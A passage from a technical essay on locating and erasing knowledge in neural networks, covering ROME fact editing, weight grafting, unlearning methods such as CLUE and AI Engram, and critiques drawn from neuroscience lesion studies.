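To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a value. The key, k\*, is the average activation inside the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over many short, random opening texts. Gradient descent then finds a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about how it describes the Space Needle. The edit is

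Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired output and the matrix's current output. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in use, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions common among other keys.

The small matrix shows how much this helps. Its keys were (1, 0) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for Belgium. For the France key, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which has no overlap with the Belgium key because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. If ROME sets the answer for France to zero, the France cue returns (0, 0) and the Belgium cue still returns (0.6, 1). Simply blocking the France cue had cut Brussels from 1 to 0.64.

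The protection is perfect here only because there are two keys in two dimensions. A real MLP handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so ROME can reduce the total disturbance but can't eliminate it. The edit also leaves a trace of Paris in the matrix, which appears as the first 0.6 in the Belgium answer, so even a clean edit of one cue doesn't erase everything the matrix holds about its old answer.

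On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL produced the requested answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% after. Training one layer further on the new examples (ordinary fine-tuning) reached 99.6%, so a high success rate doesn't show that tracing found the right place.

ICLR Blogposts compares the update to Hebbian learning. In its example, k_A is the key for the Eiffel Tower, v_A the old answer, Paris, and v_B the new answer, Rome. Apart from a constant, the update is

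ΔW ∝ (v_B k_Aᵀ − v_A k_Aᵀ)C⁻¹

The first product strengthens connections between the units active for the Eiffel Tower and those active for Rome, as Hebb's rule would. The second product has a minus sign, so it weakens connections between units that are active together for the Eiffel Tower and Paris, which is why the post calls it anti-Hebbian.

The comparison works for the two products but not for C⁻¹, which the post omits when it sets the two rules side by side. C⁻¹ makes the change in each weight depend on the keys of all the other memories, and a single synapse has no obvious way to get that information. The post also likens ROME to Ohkawa's experiment, which linked two memories by activating both sets of cells at once, but ROME calculates its link without any joint activity.

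### Transplanting a skill

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested sufficiency by moving weights between models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 13 language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they then copied a few of the new weights into the original model:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

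Here θ_pre holds the original weights and θ_ft the fine-tuned ones. The mask γ contains a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To choose the mask, the team started with the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent to improve performance on the task.

Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. The gap was larger on a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, where the grafted model scored 84.7% against 88.0%. The two models also chose the same label for roughly nine in ten test examples, so the graft reproduced many of the fine-tuned model's individual decisions as well as its accuracy.

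The 0.01% of weights cont 'ains only part of the skill. When the team set the remaining weights to zero instead of leaving them at their original values, even a region with 90% of the weights recovered nothing useful. RoBERTa could already process English, and the graft made the small change that applied this ability to the task. Similarly, shining light on labelled cells makes a mouse freeze only if the rest of its brain is working.

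In models fine-tuned on several tasks together, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Grafting the regions for some of the tasks onto the original model gave it those skills and related ones but not the others, which is evidence that the regions are task-specific.

ICLR Blogposts calls the grafted weights a "synaptic engram" and compares them with the recently enlarged spines that Hayashi-Takagi's team shrank. But shrinking the spines removed a skill, which tests whether they were necessary for it, while grafting adds a skill, which tests whether the weights are sufficient. Testing necessity in a network would mean resetting the same weights in the fine-tuned model to their values before fine-tuning. The skill might survive if other weights also encoded it.

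How compactly a skill is stored in the weights also depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of examples. With AdamW, a widely used alternative, they found no small region that performed well. They found such regions again when they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning.

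### Does location predict where an edit works?

Researchers often check whether knowledge is stored at a location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, argues that this check is incomplete, because a successful edit does not show that edits work better where the localisation signal is stronger, or that the same edit would have failed elsewhere.

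Hase and colleagues measured the causal tracing effect at different layers, edited those layers, and tested whether the effect predicted the edit's success. When they replaced an old fact with a new one, tracing did not help them choose which MLP layer to edit, and they could change a fact at layers where tracing had not located it. They also tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying a fact. For one of these, the tracing effect was related to success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

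The structure of a transformer helps explain this. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final prediction depends on the sum. Suppose layer 17 adds "Seattle" with a strength of 1. An edit to layer 20 that adds "Paris" with a strength of 3 will change the answer, although layer 17 still contributes what it did before. The edit suppresses the old fact without erasing it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows where a fact can be stored, but reveals much less about where training stored it.

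Some kinds of localisation seem to help with unlearning. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) distinguished between choosing components by their effect on the output and choosing those that carry out an identified step in recall, such as the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject. Unlearning confined to the lookup layers held up better when the question format changed, and the model was slower to relearn the facts. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues, whose main finding was about causal tracing and overwriting facts. Overriding a fact late in the network may be enough to change an answer, but it would leave the stored fact available for relearning.

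Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, separate components that serve only the unwanted knowledge from those the model also needs for other work. Their method first finds two circuits, meaning small sets of connected components that reproduce the model's behaviour on a dataset. One circuit is for the forget set and the other for the retain set. The method then turns both into a logic problem, in which every component must be either kept or changed so that the first circuit fails and the second still works. A standard solver sorts the components into three groups:

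- Retain neurons can stay as they are.
- Forget neurons can change without harming the retain set.
- Conflict neurons are necessary for both, so no choice satisfies both demands.

CLUE trains the forget neurons only to forget, and the conflict neurons to forget while preserving performance on the retain set. It uses the word "neuron" loosely, since its circuits include parts of attention as well as MLPs.

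One experiment removed knowledge useful for cyberattacks from a model with 7 billion weights, using sentiment classification as the retain set. The questions testing for hazardous knowledge each have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. In the table, gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and preference optimisation trains it to prefer other responses. Both change all the weights, while the last three methods first choose where in the network to act.

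| Method | Weights changed | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Sentiment accuracy | Average accuracy on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 33.5% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Preference optimisation | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| MEMIT | 76% | 32.7% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

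CLUE has the best score in each column, but its removal is far from precise. It changed more than half the weights, and average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell by almost 24 points, only 3.6 points less than with preference optimisation without localisation. CLUE also trains the model on the sentiment task while removing the hazardous knowledge, which makes its gain in sentiment accuracy less impressive. MEMIT, which also uses localisation, preserved sentiment accuracy less well than preference optimisation did.

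The division into groups also depends heavily on what the model has to retain. With sentiment as the retain set, 3.7% of the neurons were forget neurons and 44.2% were conflict neurons. With a set of pronoun puzzles, 15.7% were forget neurons and 32.3% were conflict neurons. In both cases, the circuit for the hazardous questions involved about 48% of the neurons, and the retain task determined how much of that circuit counted as safe to change. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to retain more tasks, it forgot less.

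### Why lesions mislead

A lesion shows that a system needs a part to do something, but not that the ability resides there, even if the damage is selective. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which damage to one place impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another place does the reverse. Many have taken this pattern as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task.

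David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that a network can produce a double dissociation without a separate module for each function. His network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more, and damage to another set impaired its reading of concrete words more. Both kinds of word relied on both sets of connections, but to different degrees.

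Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar point with a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip from an early games console, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors perform elementary operations that only that game happens to need, while the game itself is in the program, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might.

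The same mistake is possible with a language model. Silencing a neuron might stop BERT from naming Dublin either because the neuron stores the fact or because it helps the model identify the prompt as a request for a city.

Lesions can also miss parts that matter. The circuits in *CLUE* contain arrangements that work like logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, so testing them one by one would suggest that neither is involved. If the answer needs both, removing either destroys it, and each looks as if it holds the knowledge. An undetected backup is the more serious problem for unlearning, because the knowledge survives the removal of the component that seemed to hold it.

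Silencing a neuron by setting its activation to zero can put the network into a state that it never reaches on real text, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore mainly sets activations to their average over a dataset.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several ways of explaining neural networks, including causal analyses, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so contain no knowledge to find. The title refers to a 2009 study with a similar result, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the very large number of comparisons, so it found parts of the salmon's brain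 that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

Researchers who claim to have located a fact could follow this advice by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. They could also silence an equal number of other neurons, as Han's team did when it killed amygdala cells at random. Passing these controls would not prove that the chosen neurons store the fact, but failing them would be a good reason to distrust the method.

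### Are single neurons readable?

Locating knowledge also requires choosing which units to look for. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons and letting these directions overlap slightly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas, since a neuron can respond to several things for other reasons. For example, three features could lie along three perpendicular directions, none of which lines up with a single neuron.

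If superposition is common, a single neuron is the wrong target for unlearning, because silencing it would damage several unrelated features. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. In a well-known early result, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of these features did not show up in the activations of individual neurons.

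Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. With a better method of scoring each neuron's contribution, they found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is about the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Much of the improvement came from measuring activations inside the MLP. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons, and circuits built from that output were about 100 times larger.

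Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of these units have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that neurons gain extra meanings by extending from one meaning to a related one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

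In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison because random text will often have nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the restorable damage from silencing a neuron.

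inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons other models need within the same 2.9% limit. The post covers 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire figure also leaves out an expert that is always on. Counting it, the method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although a different ranking would need only 12%. A neuron can have a clear job and still be one of hundreds of thousands at work on a single word.

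Neurons seem less useful for explaining older image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet less well than principal components did, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. This may have more to do with AlexNet than with neurons in general. Cammarata attributes similar trouble in InceptionV1, another early image model, to its architecture, and reports that after standard improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

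*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, has the most relevant results for unlearning. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

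This makes the four knowledge neurons per fact in BERT seem an unreliable guide to how much of a network would have to change. Whether people can understand a neuron is also a separate question from whether they can remove it safely, though the debate tends to treat the two as one. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to text about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, although the subjects are unrelated. Silencing it to remove knowledge of the hacking tool could therefore also damage the answer about the Gospel.

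Readable neurons are still useful for checking what an unlearning method has done. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to help show that most of the methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

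## The engram criteria as an equation

Silencing knowledge neurons tests whether they are necessary, and grafting tests whether a set of weights is sufficient. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to satisfy all four engram criteria at once by writing specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity as an equation and solving it. The resulting formula uses a network's weights and two sets of examples to compute the part of the weights that is supposed to carry a chosen concept. Subtracting that part should erase the concept without further training.

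### From four criteria to one loss

The method handles each layer separately. Suppose the network classifies photographs and the concept is "cat". X⁺ is a matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs when the network processes photographs of cats. X⁻ holds the layer's inputs for all the other photographs, the reference set. The layer's weights are W₀ before training and W₁ after it, so training changed them by ΔW = W₁ − W₀. The unknown is W⁺, the part of this change that encodes the concept "cat".

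The criteria become conditions on the layer's response, meaning its output before the nonlinear function:

- Sufficiency: adding the trace to the untrained weights produces the trained response to cats, so (W₀ + W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₁X⁺.
- Necessity: subtracting the trace from the trained weights restores the untrained response to cats, so (W₁ − W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₀X⁺.
- Specificity: adding or subtracting the trace leaves the response to everything else alone, so W⁺X⁻ ≈ 0.
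- Reactivation: this has no equation of its own, but it is the reason for matching the layer's internal responses and not just the network's final answers.

Squaring the errors and adding them up gives the loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

L(W⁺) = 2‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + 2‖W⁺X⁻‖²

The first 2 appears because sufficiency and necessity both reduce to W⁺X⁺ ≈ ΔWX⁺, and the second appears because specificity applies both to adding the trace and to subtracting it.

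In a brain, sufficiency and necessity are separate findings, because a backup can make a sufficient group of cells unnecessary. The equation can't represent this case because it describes a single linear layer and omits any backup copy in another layer. Within that layer, adding a matrix and subtracting it have equal and opposite effects.

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero. Writing Σ⁺ for X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ for X⁻X⁻ᵀ, this means

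(W⁺ − ΔW)Σ⁺ + W⁺Σ⁻ = 0, and therefore W⁺ = ΔW Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ measure how strongly each set of inputs uses each direction. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and otherwise ignores directions that no input uses. Computing both matrices takes one pass through the data and requires no gradients or correct answers.

Kwon and colleagues then treat the initial weights as zero, which replaces ΔW with the trained weights, now simply W:

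W⁺ = W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

To erase the concept, they replace W with W − αW⁺, where the number α sets the strength of the edit.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs. The target is (1, 0), and the references are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then Σ⁺ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), Σ⁻ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying Σ⁺ by the inverse of the sum gives the filter

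P = Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†, with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (0, 0).

The trace is W⁺ = WP. Let t be the layer's original response to the target and r its response to (0, 1). Erasure with α = 1 has these effects:

| Input | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), target | t | t/3 |
| (0, 1), reference | r | r + t/3 |
| (1, 1), reference | r + t | r + 2t/3 |

One third of the target response remains, and the reference responses each shift by one third of t, in opposite directions. Raising α to 1.5 would eliminate the target response but shift each reference response by half of t.

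These errors occur because the formula gives a least-squares compromise, even though its derivation in *AI Engram* imposes W⁺X⁻ = 0 as a hard constraint, which would forbid any change to the references. Here (0, 1) and (1, 1) span the whole plane, so only W⁺ = 0 satisfies that constraint, and subtracting it would remove nothing. If the researcher drops either reference, the formula removes the whole target response and leaves the remaining reference unchanged.

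A real layer may have thousands of dimensions, but a large dataset has many more inputs than that, so a compromise is usually necessary. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a "soft, spectrally-weighted filter". The filter removes each direction roughly in proportion to the target's share of the activity along it. It removes all of a direction that is active only for cats, and half of one that is equally active for cats and the references.

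The trace therefore depends on the comparison data as well as on the network. Counting each reference twice in the example leaves half of the target response instead of a third. If a researcher divides all the data among ten concepts, the ten traces add up to the full weights, except in directions that no input uses. This makes it easy to remove any combination of concepts by adding up their traces. But the traces of ten arbitrary groups of photographs would add up to the same weights, so the sum is not evidence that the network stores concepts as separate parts.

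### Treating the initial weights as zero

Kwon and colleagues argue that random starting weights contain no useful structure, so keeping them as a baseline would only add noise. This is reasonable for an image classifier trained from scratch, but harder to defend for a language model, whose weights already hold most of its knowledge before fine-tuning.

The team tried using only the change from fine-tuning in the language-model experiment described below, and the overall unlearning score fell from 0.818 to 0.446. They attribute the drop to interactions between layers. With a non-zero baseline, each layer has to reproduce a particular response, and the right response shifts whenever an edit to an earlier layer changes the inputs. Doing this properly would require optimising the layers in sequence. If the desired response is always zero, a researcher can calculate every layer's edit at once.

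This convenience weakens the link to the engram. In a 2026 blog post, *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, Jea Kwon argues that if a system stores a memory, "it has to live inside this delta", meaning the change that learning makes. The formula used in the experiments doesn't isolate that change. *AI Engram* acknowledges in its limitations that the method identifies a functional part of the finished network, mixing what came from pretraining with what came from fine-tuning. The formula would produce a "cat trace" even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about cats.

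The zero baseline also treats forgetting as a lack of response, which differs from never having learned. A network trained without cats still responds to photographs of them, perhaps by classifying them as dogs, just as an animal that has never learned to fear a tone still hears it. Pushing the layer's response towards zero is closer to making the animal deaf to the tone than to removing its fear.

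### Results on image classifiers

The team's main comparison removed one class from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The agreement score below measures how closely each network's accuracy after removal matches that of a network retrained without the class. It multiplies the agreement on the forgotten class, the retained classes and the test set, so a perfect match scores 1. Separability measures how distinct the forgotten class remains in the network's internal features, and it should ideally match the retrained network's value. SalUn is an iterative method that finds the weights most relevant to the forget set and trains them on random labels.

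| Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-100 agreement | CIFAR-10 separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.410 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.860 | 0.547 |
| Fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.515 |
| SalUn | 0.878 | 0.980 | 0.911 |
| AI Engram, α = 1 | 0.930 | 0.988 | 0.379 |
| AI Engram, tuned α | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.611 |

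On CIFAR-100, AI Engram matched the retrained network about as closely as a second retrained network did, whether or not its strength α was tuned. Tuning α mattered on CIFAR-10, where the default value did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The best α was 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 1.6 for CIFAR-100.

Kwon and colleagues write that the method dissolves the internal traces of the class instead of just masking the output. On CIFAR-10, whether it does so depends on α. With α = 0.6, accuracy matches the retrained network's best, but the forgotten class remains more distinct inside the network than after ordinary fine-tuning. With α = 1, the internal measure is close to the retrained network's, but accuracy matches less well. Choosing α from the outputs alone would therefore leave more of the class inside the network.

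Damage to other classes followed the pattern in the worked example. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families, such as trees. Removing one class lowered accuracy on the others in its family by an average of 0.80 percentage points, with the largest drops in the classes most similar to it, and barely affected classes in other families. The method also scaled to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the team removed in groups of 20. Accuracy on each removed group fell nearly to zero.

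Most of these experiments test necessity by subtracting a trace and checking whether the knowledge is lost. The closest test of sufficiency used a network that reconstructs photographs of faces. Subtracting the trace for eyeglasses removed the glasses from the reconstruction, and adding it made them more prominent. Because that network had already learned about glasses, a stronger test would add the trace to a network that was never trained on images of them.

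### Results on a language model

For language models, the team used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Because these people are invented, a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1.2 billion weights, on the whole set and then tried to remove what it had learned from 10% of the set. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned on the other 90%.

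The table compares two versions of the method with three iterative methods that train the model to avoid the forgotten answers. One version uses a strength of α = 0.6 for every weight matrix, and the other sets each matrix's strength in proportion to the relative size of its trace, ‖W⁺‖/‖W‖. Exact memorisation is based on the share of answer tokens the model reproduces, rescaled so that 0 matches the model that never saw the facts and 1 matches the model before unlearning. In all the other columns, higher is better.

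| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Exact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.095 |
| SimNPO | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.104 |
| NPO | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.095 |
| AI Engram, scaled by matrix | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| AI Engram, α = 0.6 | 0.698 | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.007 |

AI Engram has the best scores for exact memorisation and, with scaling, for forgetting overall. Its weakness is privacy, which is measured with four attacks that try to distinguish the edited model from a model that never saw the facts. Given one score from each model, the most successful attack could tell which was which about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could be because the facts survive, or because the edited model assigns the forgotten text an unnaturally low probability.

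Kwon and colleagues estimate that the method needs about a thirtieth of the computation and less than half the memory of ten rounds of gradient-based training. It takes about two minutes on one processor, while the iterative methods take from tens of minutes to an hour. The researchers present it as a complement to iterative methods, useful when someone has many concepts to remove or little computing power.

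The relative size of the trace was greatest in the query, key and gate matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text attention reads from, and the gate matrix controls how strongly each MLP neuron contributes. Editing only these three kinds of matrix gave an overall score of 0.819, the same as editing everything, while editing only the others gave 0.238.

There are reasons to doubt Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the memory resides in these three. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same input, so the filter P is identical for all three. A larger ratio in the query matrix means that its weights read more from the directions P selects, which can happen even if fine-tuning didn't store the facts there. The layer test also appears to use the scaled version, since its all-layer scores match. If so, the other matrices received weaker edits,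 so editing them alone was likely to fail.

Where the edit is made also affects whether it erases anything. Queries, keys and gates mostly control what the network retrieves, while much of the content comes from the value matrices and the MLP's output matrix, where ROME writes its facts. An edit confined to queries, keys and gates could therefore block access to a fact without erasing its content.

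A relearning test could help settle this, but *AI Engram* doesn't contain one, even in its appendices. One reason to run such a test is that the erasure can be reversed mathematically. In the worked example, erasure multiplies W by a matrix with rows (1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1). This matrix has an inverse, with rows (3, −1) and (0, 1), so anyone who knows the filter can recover the original weights exactly. The same holds for every layer when α is below 1, because the edit never completely removes any direction. At α = 0.6, the formula weakens the layer's response to the target without destroying any information in the weights, apart from rounding. An attacker without the forget set couldn't calculate the inverse directly, and it would take an experiment to show whether a little training would have a similar effect.

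### Removing several facts in sequence

The ICML lay summary of *AI Engram* compares each trace to an independent building block. The paper's appendix proposes that a network combining two memories reaches the same state whatever order it learned them in. Order can't matter when the traces are all taken from the original network and added together. But deletion requests usually arrive over time, and each new trace then comes from a network that earlier edits have changed.

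Even a single layer with fixed inputs behaves differently in the two cases. Let P_A and P_B be the filters for concepts A and B. Subtracting both original traces gives

W(I − αP_A − αP_B)

Removing A and then estimating B's trace from the edited weights gives

W(I − αP_A)(I − αP_B) = W(I − αP_A − αP_B + α²P_A P_B)

The extra term generally changes if B goes first. It vanishes if the filters separate the two concepts completely. In a deep network, editing one layer also changes the inputs to all the later ones.

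In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) measured these effects in July 2026 using Kwon's published software with α = 0.6. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights and six facts: the locations of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre, the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate, the organ that makes insulin, and the creator of Python. Schessl fixed the predictions before measuring.

After three deletions (Eiffel Tower, Colosseum, insulin), the weights from the step-by-step edits differed from those from the added-up traces by 61 to 71% of the size of the combined edit. Order mattered more for related facts. Swapping the order of the Eiffel Tower and Louvre deletions, both about Paris, changed the weights by 81 to 100% of the size of the edit, compared with 47 to 68% for the Eiffel Tower and Python. In Qwen3-0.6B, the order of the two Paris deletions also determined whether the model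 kept a fact that nobody had tried to remove. The probability of the right answer about the Colosseum was about 43% in one order and 0.15% in the other.

Correct answers about facts that Schessl had already deleted also became more likely again after unrelated deletions. Before editing, Qwen2-0.5B gave the correct answer about the Eiffel Tower a probability of about 95%. Deleting the fact reduced this to 0.013%. After the Colosseum and insulin facts were deleted, the probability rose to about 0.8%, a nearly sixtyfold increase. In Qwen3-0.6B, the insulin deletion raised the probability of the Eiffel Tower answer from about 0.0002% to 0.005%. TinyLlama showed little change, but it had given the correct answer a low probability even before editing.

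Schessl concludes that anyone certifying a deletion should repeat the check after every later edit. This is sensible advice, though "partly return" overstates a probability below 1%. The study tracked only the right answers, so the rise might not be specific to the deleted fact. Repeated damage can flatten a model's predictions, which makes many unlikely words more probable. In Qwen3-0.6B, the deleted answer had become less likely than if the model chose evenly from its vocabulary, so flatter predictions alone would have raised it. Tracking a wrong answer, such as "London", would help distinguish a returning fact from flatter predictions.

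The study has other limits, many of which Schessl states. It covers three small models and six facts at a single edit strength, and does not include Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the original experiment. That strength produced a relative edit 2.4 times larger in Qwen2-0.5B than in the others, and the damage there spread to unrelated facts. Only 34 sentences defined what to remove and protect, far less text than TOFU provides, which may have made the side effects worse. The study also included no relearning trials. The order effect is still well supported, because it appeared in all three models and follows from the algebra, but the evidence that deleted facts return is weaker.

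### The same formula without biology

*AI Engram* also derives its formula from natural gradient descent, a training method with no connection to neuroscience. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much the model's predictions change, whereas ordinary gradient descent measures it by how far the weights move. As Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, the method multiplies the gradient by F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix describes how sensitive the predictions are to each combination of weights.

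F is too big to compute for a large network. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) approximates each layer's part of F by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Kwon and colleagues assume that all output directions matter equally, which leaves only the input matrix, proportional to Σ⁺ + Σ⁻.

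Now suppose the aim is to shrink the layer's response to the target, so the loss is ‖WX⁺‖². Its gradient is 2WΣ⁺. Multiplying by the inverse of the input matrix gives, apart from a constant,

W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† = W⁺

Subtracting the "engram" is therefore the same as taking one natural-gradient step towards silencing the target.

The two derivations agree because they solve the same least-squares problem. Kwon and colleagues had translated the biological criteria into a sum of squared errors, which is a quadratic function with curvature proportional to Σ⁺ + Σ⁻. Martens explains that for squared error the Fisher matrix matches a standard measure of curvature, and in a linear layer that measure is exact. A step that corrects for the curvature therefore reaches the minimum of the quadratic. Kwon and colleagues call the agreement remarkable and take it as a sign that their method captures a fundamental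 property of neural representations, but it confirms the algebra and provides little evidence about whether networks store memories as brains do.

The comparison with natural gradients helps to explain the method's limits. Martens notes that the geometric interpretation holds only for very small steps, and removing a whole concept is a large step. After the removal, the statistics no longer match the network. Schessl found that in all three models, the input statistics of the facts that were not deleted drifted further with every deletion.

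Other researchers had reached much the same edit earlier. An optimiser called FOOF already used the simplified geometry, and *Eva* (2023) describes it as keeping only the input side of Martens and Grosse's approximation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) aimed to remove artists' styles and offensive content from image generators in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Their formula assigns new outputs to some concepts while preserving others, and gives exactly W − W⁺ if the new output is zero. In practice they usually redirected a concept, for example by making an artist's name produce the same output as "art".

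The appendix to *AI Engram* sets out this correspondence. The main difference is that its version of the earlier method adds a small constant to stabilise the inverse, whereas AI Engram uses the pseudoinverse. On TOFU, the earlier method scored 0.659 overall and AI Engram scored 0.818. When Kwon and colleagues used a uniform α, AI Engram scored 0.698, so about three quarters of its advantage came from scaling the edit for each matrix. They suspect, however, that the inverse accounts for most of the gap.

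In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) also removed classes from image networks in a single step, without using gradients or ideas from biology. They found the main directions in the activations for the forgotten and retained classes, removed the shared part from the forgotten class's directions, and suppressed the rest. With about 1,500 images, they reduced an ImageNet model's accuracy on a forgotten class to below 1%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by about 1.5%. Kwon's comparisons do not include this method.

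Neuroscience was thus one way to reach the formula, but not a necessary one. It is more useful for designing experiments, because the engram criteria describe tests that a least-squares derivation doesn't suggest. For example, testing sufficiency means adding a trace to a network that never learned the concept. The restored fear in Nabavi's rats is also a reason to try bringing a memory back before declaring it gone.

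## Weakening the connections that hold a memory

AI Engram calculates a concept's share of the weights and subtracts it in one step. Brains seem to lose many memories more gradually, as connections weaken over hours or days, and several unlearning methods imitate this. The oldest, from 1983, was meant to make a network remember better by weakening associations it had not been taught.

### Reverse learning and dream sleep

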